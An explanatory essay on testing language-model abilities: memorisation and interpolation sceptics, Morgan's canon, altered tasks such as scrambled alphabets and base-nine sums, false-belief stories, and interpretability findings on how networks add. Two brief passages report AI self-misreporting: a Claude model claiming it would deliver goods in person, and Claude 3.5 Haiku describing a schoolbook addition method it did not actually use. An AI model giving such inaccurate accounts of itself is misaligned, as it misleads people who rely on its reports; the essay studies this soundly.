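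Researchers can test predictions from the narrower hypothesis. Suppose a model scores 90% on a published test and 60% on newly written questions of the same difficulty. If it always gets memorised questions right and gets 60% of the others right, it must have memorised three quarters of the published test. Anyone with access to the training text could look for those questions, but developers rarely grant that access, so testers rely on writing new ones. Contamination would explain the 30-point difference, but not how the model gets 60% of the new questions right.

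Proving contamination removes the evidence that a model has an ability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it. A student who has seen the answer key may still understand the subject. Hussain and colleagues complain that critics who say a model memorised its answers often don't show how much it relied on memory, or explain why using memory conflicts with thinking, given that humans also use memory in reasoning tests. Their complaint is strongest when a model draws on remembered methods or facts, and very weak when it has simply copied a memorised answer to the same question.

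A similar explanation works for reports of feelings. People constantly write about being happy, bored or in pain, so a model that has learned to write as people do will produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything. Shevlin distinguishes this from the argument about matrices, because matrix multiplication describes the same process at a lower level, whereas the training text is a competing cause of the report. If the model's feelings also caused the report, it would be quite a coincidence that the training text alone would have produced the same words.

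Training text contains both sums and descriptions of feelings, but this undermines a model's claims to have feelings without undermining the claim that it can add. A model needs some process whose output depends on the numbers to continue new sums correctly, but it can continue a sentence about feelings plausibly without any process that depends on its own feelings. Models' other statements about themselves also give reason for doubt. When Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a vending business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

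What a model says about having feelings is therefore very weak evidence of whether it has them, and a claim either way would need other support.

### Success among familiar cases

Millière and Buckner describe a much better sceptical argument than "it only predicts the next word". It accepts that models write new sentences and solve new problems, but holds that they succeed by interpolation, which means making predictions for cases close to many training examples. On this view, models are reliable unless they have to extrapolate, which means making predictions for cases where the training offered little or nothing similar.

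Suppose a model was trained on a great many sums of up to ten digits. It could solve new ten-digit sums by interpolating between those it had seen, which it couldn't do with a memorised table. A sceptic who thinks the model is interpolating predicts that it will do badly on eleven-digit sums and on rare ten-digit ones such as 9,999,999,999 + 1. If those errors appear, interpolation explains more than the competing claim that the model has a general method of adding. Interpolation is still compatible with the more modest claim that the model can add ordinary numbers of up to ten digits.

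Researchers have tested the idea with artificial datasets, where they control exactly what a network sees in training. Millière and Buckner report that transformers did almost perfectly when the test put known words into familiar sentence structures. But in 2022 experiments, transformers failed almost completely, as the sceptic predicts, on new structures such as longer chains of phrases like "on the table in the room".

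Later work found that some of the failures came from accidental features of how the datasets encoded the answers. Standard transformers improved significantly after researchers removed these features without changing the meaning. In another experiment, models trained only on sentences whose subject and verb were adjacent still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. Interpolation scepticism is therefore plausible for some abilities and wrong for others, so each ability has to be tested separately.

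Lower accuracy on longer sums isn't enough to show that a model is interpolating from familiar cases. Suppose a model adds column by column with a general method but makes a mistake in one column out of 200. It will get about 95% of ten-digit sums right but only about 82% of forty-digit sums, because longer sums offer more chances for a mistake. A person adding by hand would show the same gradual decline. If the model were interpolating, its accuracy should drop more sharply near the limit of the familiar cases.

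A sceptic who attributes a model's successes to similarity with its training text has to say in advance what counts as similar. Even a proof of an open conjecture may combine steps that mathematicians have used for a century, so a sceptic could call it interpolation. If the sceptic judges similarity only after seeing whether the model succeeded, the hypothesis is as uninformative as "it only predicts the next word", because it predicts nothing about what the model can do.

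### Whether simplicity favours the sceptic

Many people would accept a deflationary explanation before any of this testing because it is simpler. A well-known rule in comparative psychology, the study of the minds of different species, seems to support them. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we may never explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one could explain it. A dog that opens a latched gate with its nose may understand the latch, but it may also have found the movement by trial and error. Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, we would explain the action by trial and error.

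Morgan probably did not mean this as a rule about simplicity. Thomas, in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls that reading an early and persistent misrepresentation. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, adds that Morgan thought simplicity often favoured the opposite conclusion, because the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour is usually the one we would give for a person's.

Fitzpatrick finds four versions of the canon in later work and rejects them all as rules for research. The strictest version bans explaining animal behaviour by mental states, which assumes without evidence that only people have them. A more common version tells researchers to accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. Fitzpatrick objects that this treats a lack of evidence as grounds for a conclusion, when researchers could suspend judgement. For example, Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing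 that honeybees tell one another where food is. A researcher who had accepted the less sophisticated explanation at the start, that bees followed the scent of returning foragers, might have stopped looking.

A weaker version of the rule only forbids accepting a sophisticated explanation while a simpler one is possible. But a simpler one is nearly always possible, and the rule does nothing to stop people from accepting simple explanations too easily. Psychologists once widely assumed, without direct evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. The mildest version is only a reminder to students of past embarrassments such as Clever Hans. Fitzpatrick accepts the reminder but wants students also to hear about the opposite mistake of underestimating animals.

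With language models, it isn't clear which explanation is simpler. When a model adds ten-digit numbers, for example, looking up each answer would be a simpler operation than adding with carries. But a table of all the sums would be far too big to store, while the instructions for carrying are short. Which explanation counts as simpler depends on whether we compare them by mental sophistication or by the amount of information stored.

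What we know about models is a better guide to choosing an explanation than a general preference for simplicity. Models memorise popular text, so recitation is a likely explanation of success on a famous exam, but a very implausible one for success on random ten-digit sums. Fitzpatrick allows for this kind of reasoning about animals. The tiny brains of fruit flies give us reason to doubt that they reflect on their own thoughts, and we can accept this without adopting a bias against every sophisticated explanation.

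Millière and Buckner compare their approach to Morgan's canon. Their null hypothesis is that a model only retrieves stored answers, and they look for evidence against it. This is a good way to organise research, since memorisation is common and fairly easy to test for. But failing to refute a null hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, so we can't conclude that a model memorised its answers just because it might have.

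### The same rule for both sides

Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a principle he calls Evidentialism, which says that researchers should not endorse one explanation over another unless the evidence gives them a reason to prefer it. This applies whether the explanation credits the animal with more sophisticated cognition or less. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) likewise want comparisons between AI systems, people and animals to avoid both overstating and understating the similarities.

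A sceptic who offers a simpler explanation for a model's success has to say which memorised text, shallow cue or range of familiar cases produced it, and where the model should fail as a result. A defender has to be equally specific. The claim that a model can track beliefs is informative only if it predicts success on tasks the model hasn't yet attempted, and it loses support if the model fails them for no identifiable outside reason.

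Gilestro proposes three constraints on anyone who denies that a model is intelligent. They must name a test that someone could run, accept the same result as evidence in a person or an animal, and commit themselves before the results arrive. He gives the philosopher Luciano Floridi's position as an example that does not meet these constraints. Floridi holds that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the form of text. If both premises are true, models lack intelligence whatever they do. Gilestro objects that Floridi never says what observation would count against the second premise.

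Grzankowski's solo argument also made meaning a requirement, but this objection doesn't apply to it because he named findings inside a model that would meet the requirement. The constraints should apply to enthusiasts too. A company that calls its model a reasoner should be able to say beforehand which results would make it stop using the word.

For a model that does well on a published set of ten-digit sums, the rival explanations predict different results:

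| Explanation of the score | New random ten-digit sums | Sums longer than any in training |
|---|---|---|
| It memorised the published answers | Almost all wrong | Almost all wrong |
| It interpolates among familiar sums | Mostly right, with errors on rare patterns of carrying | A sudden drop |
| It has a general method and occasionally slips | Mostly right, with errors spread over many patterns | A gradual decline |

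The new sums are enough to rule out memorisation. The longer ones can separate the other two explanations, though not conclusively, because a general method might also fail suddenly if the model ran out of steps. To check for this, the tester could let the model write out its working and see whether the drop in accuracy disappears.

If two explanations still predict the same answers, researchers with access to the weights can disable the part of the network that one explanation relies on. If they disable what the model uses to recite text and it still adds correctly, it didn't need recitation to add. If it can no longer add correctly, the result is less informative, because disabling that part may have damaged something else that addition depends on.

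## What altered tasks can show without looking inside

A tester who has no access to a model's weights can still change the question. In base nine, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 47 + 38 makes 86, because seven and eight are fifteen, which is one nine and six over. A model that recites the sum from its training text will answer 85, while one that understands carrying well enough to adapt it will answer 86.

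This is an altered task, which some researchers call a counterfactual task. Reciting and adding both give 85 on the ordinary sum, so a right answer doesn't show which one the model used. Under the new rule, they give different answers.

As with Roman numerals, a failure in base nine hardly counts against the claim that a model can add ordinary numbers, since a pocket calculator would show 85 here too. It counts more against the claim that the model understands place value. The tester should also check that the model has understood the new rule, for instance by asking which number follows 18 in base nine (20).

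### How far one result should move us

Suppose a researcher thinks a model is as likely to have some capacity as to rely on a particular shortcut. The pass rates in this table are invented. The last two columns give the researcher's confidence that the model has the capacity.

| Test | Pass rate with the capacity | Pass rate with the shortcut | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
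|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Altered test, following a pass on the standard one | 85% | 20% | 82% | 17% |
| The same altered test, with an obstacle in the way | 40% | 20% | 68% | 44% |

A pass on the standard test raises the researcher's confidence only slightly, to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. The altered test changes confidence a lot, whether the model passes or fails, because the shortcut usually doesn't work on it.

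In the last row, an auxiliary factor makes even a competent model fail 60% of the time. A failure then leaves the researcher's estimate at 44%, close to where the standard test left it. Two people can accept the same result and arithmetic but disagree about how often a competent model would have failed. Much of the dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy has been about that failure rate.

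### The scrambled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this as a small, controlled setting for studying how people draw analogies.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a new set of letter-string puzzles and gave it to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and to 57 students in Los Angeles. In some puzzles the last letter changed to the next one in the alphabet. In others a repeated letter disappeared or a letter was out of order. In the harder puzzles, the change applied to a string that ran backwards or had doubled letters. GPT-3 got more right than the average student, and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle as the students did. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired an ability to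 solve new problems by analogy.

GPT-3 could hardly have memorized the answers to newly written puzzles. But its training data contained the alphabet many times, and a model that has only learned that sequence can easily continue *i j k l* with *m*. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) scrambled the alphabet and also tried steps of two places instead of one. GPT-3 failed simple puzzles that people still solved.

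Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They created alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters reordered, seven for each number, and others made of unfamiliar symbols. Each prompt included the full alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models' scores dropped, most of all with the symbols.

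On the hardest puzzles, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got about 20%, and scrambling the alphabet made little difference to either score. An altered task can show that a solver relies on a shortcut only if competent solvers usually pass it.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered a second kind of puzzle from the original study, a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last one missing. When they moved the gap to a random position, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed either score. So GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar contents in the grid but did much worse when the layout was unfamiliar.

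Some alterations don't change the right answer. In a third test, GPT-4 had to say which of two stories was the better analogy to another story. It chose correctly all 18 times when the right story came first, but only 13 of 18 times when it came second. People scored 78% either way. Eighteen stories are too few to measure the effect well, but the order should not matter to anyone comparing the stories.

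### Whether the altered puzzle also tests counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabet also requires a solver to work out where each letter stands in the list, and that the language models of the time were bad at counting through lists. For example, Hodel and West's version has *b f z t n* in a row near the start and ends with *p d i c s e*. If *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*, then *p d i c* should change to *p d i s*.

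They tested the excuse by letting GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it what the code was for. GPT-4 mostly used the code to look up the positions of letters, and then did about as well as people. Going by the errors they report, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It did nearly the same with a second scrambled alphabet that they had made up, so it had not simply memorised the published puzzles.

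One group of errors fits the counting explanation particularly well. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a two-place step. In those nine, it did not use code to measure the step and wrongly assumed a step of one. It solved the tenth, where it did use code.

But the comparison changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. GPT-4 had to answer without explanation when it couldn't use code, but usually reasoned at length first when it could, and writing out steps can itself help a model. A test in which GPT-4 could write out its reasoning but not run code would have separated the two effects.

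Lewis and Mitchell reject the excuse altogether. They say the task requires knowing only which letter comes after *b*, not that *b* is the sixth letter. When asked for the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 was right every time, and it named the previous letter correctly in 97% of the cases where letters had moved.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 understood the new alphabet, and it makes the excuse much harder to defend for one-place steps, without quite ruling it out. Naming one neighbour is easier than finding the relation between two strings and applying it to a third in a single answer, and a two-place step requires looking up a neighbour twice. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* adds that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but they can glance back at the printed alphabet, so the same demand may be easier for them to meet.

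But counting doesn't obviously explain the trouble with the grids. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid, yet it still did badly when the gap moved. Perhaps a model that continues text handles a gap at the end better than a gap in the middle. Anyone who wants to excuse the poor results this way would have to test that explanation, as Webb and colleagues tested theirs.

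### Later models on the same puzzles

The best models no longer fail. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 puzzles each with a scrambled alphabet:

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at its high-effort setting | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
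| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People averaged 51.5% on the two-place puzzles in the earlier study. Four of the five models beat that, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. If GPT-4's failures were evidence that language models can't reason by analogy, these scores are evidence that some of them now can, at least with strings of letters.

An altered task doesn't stay unfamiliar once it is public, however. Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet from Webb and colleagues' puzzle set, which was public well before Long's group ran its tests, so a newer model may have been trained on it. A tester can easily avoid this problem by scrambling the alphabet differently each time, since 26 letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10^26 ways.

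The low scores also need careful interpretation, because an answer marked wrong may follow another valid rule. Suppose *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, which turns *h r q a j* into *j r q a h*. But the example also fits "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives *h a q r j*. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed a valid rule other than the intended one, and people had made such errors at a similar rate.

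These errors were especially common in puzzles about repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 also scored lowest on these puzzles when the steps were two places, at 3% and 7%. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so some of those failures may come from models that found a different rule. Reading the wrong answers would settle this without the need to examine activations.

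### What researchers found inside

High scores on scrambled alphabets make it unlikely that a model is continuing a familiar sequence, but they don't show what it does instead. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the method models use, mainly by studying Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with public weights. Their main task was simpler than the alphabet puzzles. Some prompts followed the pattern ABA. For example, a prompt might read *cat pen cat*, then *sun box sun*, then *leaf cup*, and the model should add *leaf*. Other prompts followed the pattern ABB. The words were random tokens, so associations between them couldn't help. Llama got 95% right after two examples.

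They found three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. Heads in the early layers label a word by its role, marking the third word of *cat pen cat* as an A because it matches the first. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers fetch the word that fills it.

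To check that the early and middle heads carry roles and not just words, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as *cat pen cat* and *pen cat cat*. The third word is the same in both, but it is an A in one and a B in the other. When they copied activations from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the answer that the other rule would give. An activation that recorded only the word *cat* could not have caused this shift. When they disabled the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had the same effect only when almost none were left.

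An extended version of the study covers letter-string and verbal analogies and 13 models from four families. The evidence was robust in three families and less clear in GPT-2, the oldest. This makes it hard to argue that language models in general only match familiar strings, since some of them use a record of the relation between words. But it doesn't settle the original dispute, because the study didn't include GPT-3 or GPT-4. The record also wasn't perfectly abstract, because the heads' output kept some trace of the particular word.

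Studying models' internals has also helped explain their failures. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examined the same patterns in smaller models. Google's Gemma 2-2B got 17% of ABA prompts right after one example and 99% after ten. Wessel could already detect the three stages after one example. When Wessel copied the activations of the relevant heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, accuracy rose to 88%.

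Much of the improvement may have come from giving the model the answer, because the two prompts shared words and copying only the last stage, which fetches the answer, raised accuracy to 67%. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that the model could follow the rule all along. Wessel avoided this problem in a test on Llama 3.1 8B by copying only the middle stage, from a prompt with entirely different words. Accuracy on ABA rose from 60% to 83%, and those activations could carry the rule but not the missing word. So when this model failed after one example, it was often because it hadn't picked up the rule, which it could apply once it had it.

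A tester could have guessed this by adding examples and watching the score rise, but the intervention also identifies which stage had fallen short, which the scores alone don't.

### Stories about false beliefs

The argument over whether models track beliefs began in a similar way. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent GPT models could solve many false-belief stories like the one about Maxi and the chocolate. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, then made small changes to such stories. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so someone who has read only the label will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person looking at it would believe it held chocolate.

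The alteration works because it changes what the character can know while keeping most of the familiar wording. Kosinski used the same idea in a later version of his test, published in 2024. Each of 40 tasks had eight variants, including ones in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. A model that always gave the false-belief answer would score zero. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

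Sohail and colleagues note that models have often matched people on the usual stories but failed on simple changes to them. They used games instead, which have no story to recall. In one, a model played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three depths, from ignoring the other player's thinking to anticipating what the other player expected. They replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models have habits tied to the usual names. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent and did better than people.

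Sohail and colleagues inferred the depth from behaviour by fitting several mathematical models of strategy to the choices and checking which predicted them best, as psychologists do with human players. The results show that GPT-5 played as an adaptive reasoner would, but they don't show what it computed between moves.

In 2025, Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama 3 70B tracks beliefs in short stories where two characters fill containers with drinks. They found that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story, then uses those labels to retrieve what a given character believes. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model uses another label to add what the first character saw. This is evidence of belief tracking in very simple stories. Ullman's transparent bag suggests that the same model might still fail when a story includes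 a detail that these leave out.

### Scoring the mechanism

Scoring a model's mechanism directly might leave less room for argument than altering its tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose doing so whenever there is a well-defined algorithm that the model ought to use. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into SQL, a database query language. A request might ask for the *url* from a table whose column is called *website*. One copy was given a description of the table with every example, so it could look up the right name. The other was never given a description and had to guess the name from patterns in its training data.

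Each copy was then tested under the conditions it had trained in. The first got 99.1% of table and column names right, and the second got 93.5%. Habibi and colleagues argue that accuracy barely distinguishes looking up a name from guessing it.

For their own method, they used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the table's description. A copy had to meet three conditions to pass a pair:

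1. Changing the word shifts the model's preference between two possible answers by at least a set amount.
2. Restoring the original activations at that word, in a single layer, undoes at least 90% of the shift.
3. The layer that works is the one that works most often across the pairs.

The first copy passed 76% of the pairs and the second 59%. Habibi and colleagues compare this 17-point gap with the 5-point gap in accuracy and conclude that their checks distinguish the two copies much better than accuracy does.

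The 59% is a problem for that conclusion. The second copy had never been given a description to consult, so it should have passed very few pairs if the checks measured the habit of consulting one. When the researchers swapped one column name for an unrelated one, the second copy passed 70% of pairs and the copy that had learned to use descriptions passed 75%. The gap was wide only when the swapped words were close in meaning.

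The second condition may be too easy to meet. The two prompts in a pair differ by only one word. Restoring that word's activations in an early layer is nearly the same as restoring the word, so it should undo most of the shift whatever algorithm the model uses. The first three layers accounted for 89% of the first copy's passes. If restoring early layers nearly always works, the third condition also adds little.

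The first condition, which is behavioural, then matters most. An altered task tests it by changing a word in the input and comparing the probabilities of two outputs. Under Habibi and colleagues' definition, any large enough shift in these probabilities meets the condition, even one towards the wrong word.

The comparison also uses the more lenient of two accuracy scores. If only completely correct queries count, the copies score 94.0% and 72.1%, a gap of 22 points, which is larger than the gap in the internal checks. When the second copy received a description at test time, it got only 10.4% of queries exactly right, though the unfamiliar format may have contributed. A simple behavioural test would be to rename the column *homepage* in the description and see whether the query changes to match.

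It may still be possible to score mechanisms. Habibi and colleagues want to calibrate their thresholds on tasks whose mechanism is already known. Until someone does that, a pass rate for a mechanism needs as much interpretation as a pass rate for answers.

### When answers can decide

A model's answers can separate two explanations if the explanations imply different answers to some question, and if a model with the capacity would usually get that question right. Li and Webb (2026) met both conditions in an experiment in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, because they had created the shortcut themselves.

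Researchers trained small networks on three-token sequences that followed an ABA or ABB pattern. In some training sets, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then tell which pattern applied by recognising the third token, without comparing it with the first two. All the networks did almost perfectly on new sequences that kept the tokens in these roles.

Li and Webb also swapped a network's internal record of the third token's role and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. Networks trained without fixed roles switched 98% of the time, while networks trained with a fixed role for every token almost never did. The ordinary test did not reveal this difference.

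Li and Webb altered the test by reversing the roles, so that tokens that had always been A now appeared as B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens now failed if they had trained with fixed roles for every token. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed, even though they could have learned the same shortcut. The researchers could detect the shortcut from the answers alone because they knew what it would be.

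Usually nobody knows this about a large model. If the tester's alteration misses the shortcut, the 20% in the table of invented pass rates would be much closer to 85%. Internal evidence can help the tester find a better alteration.

In the same experiment, some networks with the 100-token vocabulary were trained without any fixed roles. They also solved new sequences, but swapping the internal record changed their answer only 5% of the time. Li and Webb conclude that these networks had found a general solution that did not use abstract roles. With much more training, the internal record came to control the answer, well after accuracy had become high.

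The change matters a great deal to the claim that these networks complete the patterns by representing A and B. But Li and Webb don't identify a question that the networks got wrong before the change and right after it. If there is none, the change makes no difference to the claim that the networks can complete the patterns, and no score on the task could have supported the claim about representation at one stage of training and refuted it at the other.

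## What researchers found when they looked for the algorithm behind addition

Addition is a good test of whether finding a model's algorithm settles a claim about what the model can do. Everyone agrees on the right answers, most people know the schoolbook method, and researchers have looked inside many networks that add. The most complete results come from very small networks.

### Adding on a clock

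Beckmann and Queloz illustrate principled understanding with a small network, a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, here 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network and worked out from its weights how it got its answers.

The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where 7 + 8 gives 3. Measured clockwise from the top, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 3 is at 90 degrees. A network has no hand to turn, but it can store each angle as a cosine and a sine and combine them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

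cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 210 and 240 degrees, the first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. On the twelve-hour clock, 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. A second clock, on which each hour takes up 150 degrees, makes this less likely. On that clock, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 3 a total of 2, while the next-highest answers, 1 and 5, total only 1 each.

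Nanda and colleagues found five such clocks in their network, each running at a different speed. When they removed all five, performance fell to the level of guessing. Performance improved slightly when they instead removed everything except the clocks from the output. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the formulas their account predicted, and accuracy didn't change.

### From memorising to generalising

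The network memorised its training sums, 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, long before it could solve new ones. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

To see what had happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues removed the five clocks at regular points in training and measured how much worse the network did on the sums it had trained on. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them made little difference, because the network was relying on memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them lowered the scores by more and more, although the scores with the clocks left in hardly changed. The network was building the general method while it still failed on new sums. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

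A tester who had only the answers would have seen no progress for 8,000 passes. At that point the network had learned something general, but it still could not add new pairs.

Anyone can confirm that the finished network can add on a 113-hour clock by checking its answers for all 12,769 pairs, without knowing about the clocks it uses. Finding those clocks showed how it adds.

### Two methods with the same answers

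Similar networks don't always use the same method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to a network's design or training could lead it to use a second method, which they named after a sliced pizza. A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and so do 1 and 2. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies towards 225 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 45 degrees, so both are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on that line, so the network can identify the sum from the line.

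The pizza method, unlike the clock method, has trouble with numbers that face each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7, for example, is the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the answer. A pizza network compensates by using several clocks with different speeds, since numbers that face each other on one may not on another.

Both kinds of network can add, so correct answers alone don't show which kind a network is. Whether the two use different algorithms depends on how much detail we include in the description. *The Clock and the Pizza* treats them as using two algorithms, while *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the various solutions. In Millière and Buckner's most general description of the clock method, the network represents numbers as rotations and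 composes them.

Researchers can also miss an algorithm because they describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of all possible clock speeds. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a tidy method by writing the numbers as powers of a single number and ordering them by exponent. For instance, if numbers wrap around at 7, we can write 2 as 3² and 6 as 3³. To multiply them, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, which wraps around to 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. The networks were adding these exponents on a clock. A large language model may therefore contain a neat algorithm even if researchers haven't found one.

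### Thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general-purpose language models do arithmetic and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". Their main example, Llama3-8B, got 97% of additions right when both numbers were between 0 and 300.

The researchers first swapped activations between different arithmetic problems to find the parts of the model that affected the answer. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons accounted for most of the effect. The researchers then recorded which problems activated each neuron and which answers it made more likely. One neuron became active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of those numbers. Others responded to a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, or to an answer with a 5 in the tens place. An automatic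 procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one pattern of this kind.

No single rule gives the answer, but many rules that each make a few dozen numbers more likely can together make the right one most likely. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues disabled one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other sums. Disabling the neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons belonging to other rules.

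Nikankin and colleagues describe the result as neither memorisation nor a robust algorithm. It isn't a table of sums, since there are 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 and only 3,200 of these neurons. Whether it is an algorithm is less clear, partly because the researchers drew up the list of possible rules themselves. They acknowledge that people may have imposed their own categories on the model.

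### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of a third. They found something much more like the small networks' clocks. The models represented each number from 0 to 99 as a position on a line combined with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 47 has the same position as 37, and on the circle that repeats every 2, all odd numbers have the same position. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

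To find out whether GPT-J used the helix, they gave it a sum and replaced the activations for the first number with values calculated from the helix formula for another number. This raised the score of the answer to the sum with the other number by 7.2 points on average. Using that number's real activations raised it by 8.3, and using a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. They also traced the sum through the layers and found that attention heads bring the two numbers' helices together, the next layers produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

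The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, so they inferred the clock method from its inputs and outputs. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, and they think it probably uses other methods as well.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues list a neuron that responds to numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 as a heuristic, but it could equally be responding to a position on the circle that repeats every five. Information of this kind can be combined to narrow down the answer. A sum that is odd and divisible by 5 must end in 5, and a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 supplies the approximate size. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use such circles but think they are only part of a more complicated mechanism.

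*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that some of the rules belong together. It reports 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that divide into groups, and each group computes the sum's position on a different circle.

A repeating pattern alone doesn't show that a model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every system they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on identical text. The pattern with period 10 was stronger in the LSTM, but a probe recovered a number's last digit from the LSTM's representations no better than chance. Probing the transformer recovered the digit well. So the pattern is no evidence that a model can add unless someone also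 shows, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, that the model uses it to get its answers.

### Tracing 36 + 59

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes "36 + 59 =". They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer from rough values, such as "about 36" and "about 60", and produces a result in the low nineties. The other deals only with the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for "ends in 5".

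The two paths determine the answer only when combined. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second gives its last digit as 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the sum must be 95. The first path therefore only has to be accurate enough to give a range of ten numbers that contains the sum. If it misses by too much, the answer will have the right last digit but be off by ten.

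When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one they had found inside the model. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but learned to do them in whatever way made its predictions more accurate.

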